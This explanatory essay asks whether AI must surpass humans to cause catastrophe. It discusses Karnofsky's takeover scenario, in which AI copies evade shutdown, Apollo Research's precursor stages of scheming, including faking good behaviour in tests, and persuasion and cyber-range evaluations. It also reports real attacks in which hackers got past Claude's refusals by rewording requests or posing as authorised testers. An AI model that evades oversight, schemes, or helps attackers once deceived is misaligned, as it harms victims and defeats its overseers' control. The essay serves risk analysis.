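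A scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), helps separate some of the stronger senses of "surpassing humans". On this scale, a system is "competent" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The scale also distinguishes between reaching a level on a narrow set of tasks and reaching it in general.

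AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, shows why breadth matters. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes it as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the same scale but puts AlphaGo one level lower, at "virtuoso", or the 99th percentile. If researchers disagree about how to rate a program that plays a game with clear winners, they will find it harder to agree about a model that plans a cyberattack. AlphaGo is harmless on either rating because skill at Go doesn't give anyone power over other people.

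In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. The systems must also be able to make plans and understand their own situation well enough to see how to gain power. Many smaller systems working together would count. Carlsmith adds that the tasks that bring power can change a great deal as society does, so a fixed list of dangerous skills would go out of date.

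Bengio's definitions have become more demanding. The FAQ's definition covers a vast array of tasks rather than all of them. A year later, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* described AGI and ASI (artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence) as AI at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task. In September 2025, *The future of AI*, a set of slides for European financial regulators, defined AGI as at least human level on all cognitive tasks and ASI as superior to all humans. A system with excellent science and poor long-term planning might meet the first definition but not the later ones. Two people could therefore agree about everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether superhuman AI exists.

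Takeover would require the most capable AI, because governments, companies and armies would resist. Even a model that outperformed every individual at every task would not necessarily be stronger than all of humanity together. To take over, AI would have to be better than humanity at enough things to win and stay in control, though not at everything.

### An adviser no better than an expert

The second premise is that AI adds to the danger only if it can do more than people already can. If "people" means the best-qualified people, biological weapons are a clear counterexample. Karnofsky notes that people rarely have both the expertise to make such weapons and the motive to use them. AI that only matched the experts could therefore add to the danger by helping people who have the motive but lack the expertise.

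Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people in the world could make a certain weapon and that one person in a million would want to. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. Now suppose that an AI adviser as good as one of those 10,000 gives the same ability to 100 million educated people. The expected number becomes 100, which is 10,000 times as large, even though no one has gained an ability that humans lacked.

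A catastrophe may not have happened yet because a weapon that could cause one is too difficult for anyone to make, in which case advice from a human-level AI would not help. Or the people who could make such a weapon may almost never be the people who would use it. In that case, expert-level AI would be dangerous. We can't tell which explanation is right from the historical record alone.

The numbers above are also based on the assumption that everyone with an adviser succeeds, although an attacker still has to obtain materials, do physical work and avoid being caught. Two further assumptions are that the model does not refuse and that expert advice can replace years of training, which depends on how well people can use the advice as well as on how good it is.

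Karnofsky proposes a way to check that last assumption without waiting for better models. Researchers would run the same kind of safe laboratory trial that measures uplift, but some of the beginners would get help from a remote human expert instead of a model, exchanging messages, pictures and video. If the expert's help made little difference, a model only as good as the expert probably wouldn't help much either. If it made a large difference, the trial would show roughly how much danger an expert-level model could add, and give a standard for measuring real models.

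### Hundreds of millions of copies

AI might not have to surpass humans to cause a catastrophe. In the case of misuse, an AI adviser that matches human experts might be enough. For rogue AI, earlier accounts of takeover usually relied on superintelligence, such as an AI that could design weapons no human had imagined. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argued that AI systems with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity if there were enough of them.

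He imagines a system, built around 2036, that can do more or less anything a person can do while working remotely on a computer. His calculation depends on the fact that developing such a system takes far more computing than running it:

- Training takes about 10³⁰ computing operations.
- Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second.
- Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work.

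The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies of the system for about a year each, using the computing capacity that trained it. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Some copies could earn money to buy more hardware, and others could research ways to run more copies on the same machines.

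The total is very sensitive to the inputs, which come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run a copy is about a tenth of her central estimate, and using the central estimate instead reduces the workforce to about 30 million. The training figure is 10,000 times the 10²⁶ operations that California uses to define a frontier model. If a system were trained with 10²⁶ operations and took as much computing to run as Karnofsky assumes, the computing used to train it could run only about 32,000 copies for a year. His argument depends on training taking far more computing than running a copy, and developers could narrow that gap by building models that need less computing to train but more to run.

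A newer estimate is smaller but also accounts for speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, based on the projected size of computing clusters in about 2027. Each copy would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though it might have to wait for the physical world or other software. If output rose in proportion to speed, one million copies would do the work of 10 to 100 million people.

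Karnofsky assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with each other, and he asks whether they could succeed. He argues that they could avoid being switched off by recruiting human allies to rent other servers, or by making a company's systems appear to be doing ordinary work. He also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AI. He answers that a balance of power would not help if most AI systems were on the same side, but this assumes much of what the objection disputes. If some human-level systems remained loyal to humans, defenders would have a large workforce too.

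*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky by a self-described non-specialist, questions whether hundreds of millions of AI copies would be useful. A manager who suddenly received a million new staff would need job descriptions, a hierarchy and some way to stop them interfering with one another. Inventions also need prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and sales, and more thinking speeds up only part of that work. The author accepts that research may divide more easily than most work, and that more capable AI systems could supervise the rest. At 2021 prices, the assumed training run would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of that year's world economic output, so a government would probably have to help pay. The author still finds takeover plausible and doubts that it requires that many copies.

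How much extra workers help probably depends most on the field. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio says that matching the top humans in AI research would be enough to open up existential dangers. One trained system could supply hundreds of thousands of researchers who never stopped work, and they might then build a far more capable system, possibly one that surpasses everyone in every field. His argument weakens the claim that a dangerous system must already surpass humans, but superhuman AI still arrives before the worst outcome he describes.

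*The Problem*, an essay about the dangers of superintelligence, rejects the idea that human-level AI will be a distinct stage. It expects weaker systems to combine subhuman and superhuman skills, and stronger ones to fall well outside the human range. A commenter on the essay replies that it matters greatly how long any roughly human-level period lasts. If such systems exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the later systems will enter a world that already has capable AI to study and resist them. If the period is short, Karnofsky's scenario would have little time to unfold before the more familiar superintelligence scenario replaced it.

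### Bengio's own exceptions

Although his formula begins with superhuman AI, Bengio says several times in the FAQ that an AI need not surpass humans at everything to be dangerous. One of his examples, a virus, shows that something with no intelligence could destroy humanity. But a virus is a poor guide to AI because it spreads by infecting people, which a computer program cannot do.

His other example, an AI that has mastered language but not robotics, is closer to the systems people build. Such an AI could pay or manipulate people to act for it. He suggests that criminal gangs would probably carry out well-paid jobs without knowing that their client was an AI. Lacking a body would then be less of an obstacle, although the AI would still need money and a good plan.

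Bengio writes that specialised systems are "much safer by nature" because they lack a broad understanding of people and the world, so humans are unlikely to lose control of them. This is a good reason to expect that an AI would have to be fairly general to go rogue. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a person can supply the goal, the plan and the understanding of the world, and use the system only for the step they can't do themselves.

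### Whether speed, number and price count

The best reply to these objections is that being faster, more numerous or cheaper than humans is a way of surpassing them. No human expert can advise 100 million people at once, and no employer can hire 300 million engineers for a year and have them all share what they learn. On this view, an expert-level adviser and a huge workforce of human-level copies are both superhuman, so every catastrophe still requires AI that surpasses humans.

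Bengio gives the best reasons for this view in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He argues that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally surpass human intelligence, because it could copy itself onto other machines, combine the experience of all its copies, and read the whole internet fairly quickly. In the FAQ he adds that computers can exchange trillions of a model's internal values, while people exchange only a few bits per second through language. He acknowledges that evolution has given human brains ways of learning that current AI lacks. But if he is right overall, an AI system that learned as well as a human would soon surpass humans at everything else.

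The reply identifies real sources of danger, but it makes the second premise almost empty. If any advantage in speed, number or price counts as surpassing humans, the premise means only that AI adds to the danger when it adds something to what people can do. Even a search engine or a pocket calculator meets that condition. The condition was met long before anyone worried about AI catastrophes, so it cannot help us estimate when they could happen.

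The sceptic's argument that catastrophe is decades away uses "superhuman AI" in two senses. People who say that superhuman AI is decades away usually mean AI that exceeds people in most fields, or exceeds humanity as a whole. But the claim that every catastrophe requires superhuman AI is defensible only if the term also covers cheap and plentiful expert-level systems.

A more exact definition would avoid this problem. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares an AI agent with groups of human experts given the same tasks, equipment and price limits. For each family of tasks, it subtracts the experts' average quality from the agent's and divides by the standard error (a measure of how much the difference could be due to chance). The agent wins that family if the result exceeds a chosen margin, such as 2. To qualify as superintelligent, it must win every family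 tested and meet further conditions, including sustained self-improvement. A real system can fail to meet this definition, so saying that a catastrophe requires superintelligence is a substantive claim. But the definition is too demanding for the biological case, because a model might lose to a group of experts in every family and still teach a beginner to make a weapon.

One could instead state how good, how numerous and how cheap a system must be for each scenario. Biological misuse depends on how many people can afford the AI adviser, and a single conversation might be enough for each of them. For takeover, the number of copies and their ability to cooperate matter much more, while the price charged to customers hardly matters, because the developer may already be paying to run them. A test that compares one copy with one expert doesn't measure price, the number of copies or their ability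 to cooperate, so it would give the same result for a model that only its developer can afford to run and for one that 100 million people can consult for a few dollars.

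## Why skills needed for a takeover could do harm earlier

An AI system that tried to take over would need to break into computers, persuade or deceive people, gain money and computing power, and follow a plan for months while people tried to stop it. Some of these abilities could do great harm without the others. For example, a criminal with an excellent hacking tool can shut down hospitals. It seems to follow that a disaster that needs only some of these abilities should become possible before a takeover, which needs all of them.

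### The subset rule

The argument can be made exact. Treat each scenario as a list of requirements, and say that the scenario becomes possible on the day the last of them is met. If t(r) is the date on which requirement r is met, the date for scenario S is:

T(S) = the latest t(r) among all the requirements of S

Now suppose that everything on the list for scenario S1 is also on the list for S2. S2's list then contains all of S1's dates and perhaps some others. Adding dates to a list can't make its latest date any earlier, so T(S1) ≤ T(S2). In words, if S1's requirements are a subset of S2's, S1 becomes possible no later than S2. (This assumes that a requirement, once met, stays met.)

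Suppose, with invented dates, that AI becomes dangerously good at hacking in 2027, at persuasion in 2028, at gaining resources in 2029 and at long-term planning in 2032. A takeover that needs all four skills becomes possible in 2032, five years after a disaster that needs only hacking. If the dates for hacking and planning were swapped, the takeover and the hacking disaster would both become possible in 2032. A disaster that needs only some of the skills for a takeover therefore becomes possible no later than the takeover, but it becomes possible earlier only if the last skill to arrive is one it doesn't need.

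### A person can supply what the AI lacks

The AI systems Carlsmith considers dangerous have powerful skills, make plans and understand how to gain power. But a catastrophe might not require an AI with all of these abilities, because a person working with it could supply the ones it lacks.

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible concludes that it should turn everything into paperclips, including people. If an AI were instead brilliant at carrying out tasks but made no plans and didn't understand its own situation, a person who wanted power could write the plan, make the difficult decisions and hide the operation from the authorities. Everyone else could lose control of the future as completely as if the AI had planned the takeover itself. On a much smaller scale, Stuxnet's makers supplied the aims, intelligence and years of planning for malware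 that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

People can already plan, so misuse does not have to wait for AI that can. This is the main reason to expect some misuse before a takeover. But unlike rogue AI, misuse requires a willing person with access to the model. Many people are willing to hack, but far fewer are willing to use a weapon that might kill millions, including people on their own side. A human planner also has limited attention, which restricts how many copies of a model one person can direct, and a group of planners leaves messages and payments for the police to find.

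In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin considers catastrophes in which people remain in charge of the AI. Of eight weapons technologies, he places biological weapons and cyberattacks in the near term, because AI's contribution is mostly software, the possible damage is high and the barriers to getting these weapons are falling. He places drones and automated military command later, and weapons made with nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) later still. He describes his assessments as first impressions. His emphasis on software fits cyberattacks better than biological weapons, because someone still has to grow the pathogen.

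### Yudkowsky and Christiano on what comes first

In June 2022, two of the best-known researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) disagreed publicly about how much would happen before AI could overpower humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, argued that the first serious failure would probably be the last. In his standard example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins without telling them who they are working for. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds machines that spread through the atmosphere, and everyone dies at about the same moment. He offers this as a minimum and expects a real system to find a better method.

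Several of his other claims explain why he expects so little useful warning:

- General intelligence has a fairly simple core, so a system that acquires it will improve in many fields together.
- Improvement can be very fast. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, passed everything humans knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself.
- A capable system can hide how capable it is.
- Some dangerous behaviour may first appear when a system judges that it would win, and by then it is too late to learn from the failure.

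All of this is consistent with the subset rule, but if Yudkowsky is right, the dates on the list fall so close together that the rule hardly matters. He doubts that lessons from weaker systems will still hold for much stronger ones, though he doesn't claim that weaker systems will be harmless or teach us nothing.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) replied the same month that this rapid, single-failure story is very unlikely. He wrote that by the time any AI can decisively overpower humans with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either "kill humans in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research. He argued that developers train systems to do impressive things, so training should weed out a system that holds back. An AI that visibly does something slightly less impressive should then appear before one that can develop nanotechnology. He also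 expected AI to improve itself gradually, through ordinary research, with no single point at which it becomes "smart enough".

Christiano's prediction is about what comes before AI can win with nanotechnology. It doesn't imply that smaller disasters or human misuse will come before takeover, because a more boring way to kill humans could itself be a takeover, using ordinary weapons. He considers it much more likely that AI systems will deliberately disempower humanity than that humans will destroy themselves with dangerous technology. His prediction would also come true if AI transformed research and killed nobody, because he says "either … or".

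The two are also closer on speed than the argument suggests. Christiano sees a good chance of an abrupt AI coup. He thinks AI might go from only doing research to controlling everything, including military robots, in less than a year. He expects the longer change, from AI's first large effects to an unrecognisable world, to take years rather than decades, and perhaps months.

Events since 2022 favour Christiano's view that weaker systems would show dangerous abilities first. Abilities have arrived unevenly. By 2026 some models were, in Casper's judgement, well beyond human level at finding software flaws, but there was no sign that they could overpower a government. This evidence cannot show how long it will take AI to get from the first ability to the second, because the sudden improvement that Yudkowsky fears would come later.

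### Components that testers could detect sooner

If dangerous abilities are built from simpler ones, testers could get more warning by looking for the simpler ones. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, call these "precursory capabilities". They define them as "but for" skills, without which the more advanced ability is impossible. They borrow the approach from the diagrams that nuclear engineers use to trace how a small fault could lead to an accident. In their example, a thief who robs a vault needs to pick locks, which takes skill with tools, which takes good hand-eye coordination.

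They arrange the components in zones that lead towards a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In simplified form, the zones are:

1. The model can reason about itself, and about the possibility that people oversee it.
2. It can work out exactly how they oversee it, and consider pursuing different goals in secret.
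3. It can see that discovery would make success less likely, and that it would need to weaken or evade the oversight.
4. It can pursue goals covertly, lie about its abilities and fake good behaviour in tests.
5. It can do these things under strong oversight.
6. It can cheat tests without anyone noticing.

Companies usually define their thresholds as levels of ability, and one level is not necessarily a component of the next. Here, each zone depends on those before it, so a developer could report progress long before reaching the red line. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests that companies use such components as finer tripwires in their safety policies, and that government AI safety institutes receive the results before a model is released.

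A precursory capability is not always a prerequisite capability in the sense used here, because it may do no harm by itself. The ability to reason about itself, for example, can help a model scheme but harms nobody on its own. Finding one of these components gives a warning about scheming, but it doesn't identify a smaller catastrophe that could happen first.

The scheme has two weaknesses as an alarm. From the fourth zone onwards, a model can lie about its abilities, so tests become less trustworthy just as their results become more important. It is also hard to show that a skill is indispensable. A model might reach the same goal another way, and a tester who watched only for that skill would miss it. Pistillo and Stix present their list for scheming as an illustration, and say that a full version would need a network showing how the components depend on each other.

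### Where the rule gives the wrong answer

The bribed guard example is also a problem for the subset rule, because a takeover could happen in more than one way. To show that a persuasion disaster will be possible no later than a takeover, one would have to show that every route to takeover needs at least as much persuasion as the disaster does, but a system that gained power through military robots might need very little persuasion.

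Often neither scenario's list of requirements contains the other's, so the rule doesn't establish which could come first. A biological weapon needs a pathogen, materials and laboratory work, while a takeover carried out through hacked computers and hired staff may need none of them. That takeover needs the AI to plan long-term, which a bioterrorist doesn't need it to do. Whether the lists overlap depends on how the takeover is imagined. In Yudkowsky's example, it does involve laboratory work, done by someone who doesn't know its purpose.

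Both lists may include the same ability but require different amounts of it. A takeover might need only enough hacking skill to leave one company's servers and reach others, while doing $100 billion of damage by hacking alone could require much more. The rule applies only if the smaller disaster needs no more of *any* ability than the larger one does.

A takeover attempt could become possible before public misuse does, even though it needs more abilities, because companies can run models internally before releasing them. Suppose a company builds a model in January that could cause a hacking disaster, builds another in June that could attempt a takeover, and releases the January model to the public in September. The June model is running three months before outside criminals can use the January model, unless they steal its files. The Hugging Face break-in, driven mainly by an internal model,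 was a small real case of harm before release. Outsiders may also learn about a model's abilities late. Pistillo and Stix note that OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published its safety report on 8 August.

Safeguards such as customer screening can widen that difference, because they delay misuse but not rogue AI. Refusals can't be relied on to stop a rogue system, because they depend on the model's own behaviour, which is what has gone wrong. But other measures, such as limiting which computers a model can reach, constrain the model itself.

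Even if AI could cause hacking disasters before it could take over, the gap may be too short to be useful. If it were six weeks, a government would have no time to deal with one danger and then turn to the other. Even the year or less that Christiano estimates for part of the transition would be a short time to pass a law or secure a laboratory.

### Persuasion, where AI has passed the experts

Persuasion is a useful test of this because researchers have directly compared AI with skilled humans. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute between October 2025 and May 2026. They analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

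In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A computer assigned them at random to a human or an AI, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. To make the contest hard for the AI, the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000, found talented amateurs through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants, and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

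| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points, compared with the control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded people, and read what the AI would have said in their place. The last row uses only the AI conversations from that experiment. By the same measure, the debaters had trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching, and their own improvement of 1.0 point could have been chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

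Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds. Accuracy seemed to matter little, and people were poor at noticing false claims. The setup may have exaggerated the AI's advantage, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

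The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

There is therefore a strong case that AI already meets the standard of "exceeding the best humans in one field" at text persuasion, at least compared with the experts tested. Christiano had thought that AI could become superhuman at research and at persuasion around the same time, and leaned slightly towards research coming first. But he meant a harder kind of persuasion, in which an AI manipulates people who are trying to judge its arguments.

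### From changed minds to mass harm

AI outperformed these experts without causing a catastrophe, and the experiments suggest several reasons, one of which is that the effect fades. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, most of them about ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it shows fairly clearly that one conversation rarely produces a lasting change of mind. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would.

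Fading matters less if the persuader can choose the moment, because a campaign needs people to agree with it on election day, not ten months later. Getting voters' attention is harder. A million 14-minute conversations would take about 233,000 hours of people's time. At the £12 an hour the study paid, that would cost about £2.8 million, which a rich campaign could afford. But people who join paid surveys have agreed to sit and listen, and many voters would not. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is, and that platforms may block automated accounts.

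These results also do not show that AI has reached Karnofsky's threshold for persuasion. The experiments did not measure votes or compare costs with real campaigns, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice. If both sides in an election use equally good AI, their efforts may partly cancel out. The company that supplies the AI would then have unusual influence, because it could decide which positions its models argue for.

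Even very successful persuasion kills only through people who are able to do the harm, so it is hard to place in an order of catastrophes. Martin describes one future in which propaganda and surveillance help a totalitarian movement gain worldwide control, and another in which extremists use persuasion to recruit technically skilled people for attacks. In both, persuasion makes another danger worse. He rates lasting worldwide totalitarianism as severe but not very plausible, and treats persuasion tools as a wild card that is hard to analyse.

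A persuasive AI could do more damage by choosing its targets. Changing the minds of a million voters might matter less than convincing one laboratory worker to hand over a pathogen, or one engineer to give a model access to the internet. The model would already have the engineer's attention, since engineers at AI companies talk to their models for hours a day. But they know they are talking to an AI, and a good employer would require a colleague to approve the access. Conversations between strangers about British policy give little idea of how often such an attempt would succeed.

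## Cyber attacks

Unlike persuasion, hacking works directly on machines, and hospitals and power grids depend on machines that their owners struggle to keep secure. Governments have tested AI's ability to hack at length, and criminals and spies already use AI to do it.

### The stages of an attack

A large attack is a chain of tasks, many of them tedious. Security specialists often divide it into seven stages, using the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) collects examples of what AI could do at each stage.

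| Stage | What the attacker does | AI's part by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target's systems and staff | Did quickly what had taken analysts days; several states' hackers used it |
| Weaponisation | Prepares malicious code that suits the target | Helped state-backed groups develop such code |
| Delivery | Gets the code to the target, often by email | Wrote convincing messages; criminals sold tools for this |
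| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to get in and gain wider access | Gave Chinese and Iranian hackers instructions that they used in real break-ins |
| Installation | Makes the access last | Helped Russian hackers write code that stays hidden |
| Command and control | Keeps in touch with the captured machines | Worked in a research prototype |
| Actions on objective | Steals, disrupts or destroys | Weakest stage: no reliable system could decide what to do by itself |

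AI could therefore help with every stage but the last, though a person usually had to connect the stages. A program that writes a good deceptive email doesn't choose which employee to send it to, or decide what to do after the employee opens it. Dubber and Lazar thought the remaining problem was mostly integrating the tools. Somebody had to build an "operations module" to plan the attack, direct the specialised tools and change the plan when something failed. In 2025 they thought this was possible but had not yet been done.

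### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on hacking since 2023. Its simpler exercises are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

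A real attacker has to use many skills in a row without losing track of the plan, whereas a puzzle tests only one. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network (a "cyber range") that takes 32 steps to explore and fully control. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

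The network was an easy target because Mythos Preview started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but that the test could not show how it would do against well-defended ones.

In May AISI tested a later version of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. But the newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that one before. Cooling Tower focuses on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first.

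### How fast models are improving

AISI also uses a set of separate hacking tasks to estimate models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. For each task, AISI either timed human experts or asked them to estimate how long the work would take. From a model's successes and failures, it then calculates the model's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

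In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, AISI had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by about 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

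The tasks had become too easy, which is part of the difficulty. The longest takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI allowed it only 2.5 million tokens per task. Such a test can't show whether a model can barely do the longest task or could do far longer ones.

The 4.7-month figure is more robust. Leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI gets 4.2 months from separate data on general software tasks collected by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. None of these figures gives a date for a disaster, because they measure how long a task AI can do, not how much damage the task would cause.

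### Zero Energy

AISI built harder ranges because The Last Ones could no longer distinguish between the best models. It spent five months building one called Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy was the network of an imaginary company doing valuable commercial research. It had real security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

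GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in 2026, solved the cybersecurity simulation Zero Energy. AISI announced the result on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Range | Model | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
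| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research computers and gave them no other guidance. The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges, and it covers much of what Dubber and Lazar's missing operations module was supposed to do.

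GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI lists many reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. Automatic protection was running, but there was no security team to detect and remove intruders. The network had no cloud services and no real users. A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range in every attempt, so the mistake can't explain the whole result, but because of it, Zero Energy provides little evidence about whether a model could get into such a network from outside.

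Other omissions made the test harder than real life. AISI did not let a human steer the model, and it thinks better software around the model or a larger budget could improve the results. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Results on real systems are less dramatic. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* states that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that still left more than 60% unsolved.

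### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got into a small number of them. The hackers chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and made a handful of important decisions in each campaign. They deceived Claude by telling it that it worked for a security company doing authorised tests, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Claude explored the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data.

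Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Outside specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for them to check the estimate. Claude made mistakes that a human hacker would probably have avoided, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery. Someone had to check its claims, which limited how much the attackers could let it work unsupervised.

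The attack on nine Mexican government agencies, which began in December 2025, needed fewer people. The security firm Gambit reconstructed it from records of the attacker's conversations with Claude. The attacker picked the agencies and, when Claude objected that the requests looked malicious, kept rewording them until it complied. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and worked out how to automate the data theft. Gambit reported that the attacker took about 150 gigabytes, including tax and voter records, but some agencies denied being breached.

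In both attacks, the attackers stole information and destroyed little or nothing. The attacks are evidence that AI can do most of the work in a serious intrusion, and that a person can direct it just by setting the goal and getting round the AI's refusals.

By late 2026 attacks of this kind were becoming routine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the rise may come from victims getting better at recognising AI's involvement. The attackers were using software that lets a model operate ordinary hacking tools, look at the results and try again. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that some incidents interrupted services or gave attackers a foothold. The attacks exploited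 old weaknesses, and the NCSC said the software gave attackers no ability that ordinary hackers lacked. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before.

The most prominent target was the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions to millions of people in Britain. It detected an attack on 26 November and took several services offline. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers appeared to have used AI. The government has not identified the tools or published a forensic finding, though several news reports treat the use of AI as established.

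### What NotPetya had that these attacks lacked

*UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the department kept paying pensions and benefits as normal throughout. The attack was far less harmful than NotPetya, which caused $10 billion of damage.

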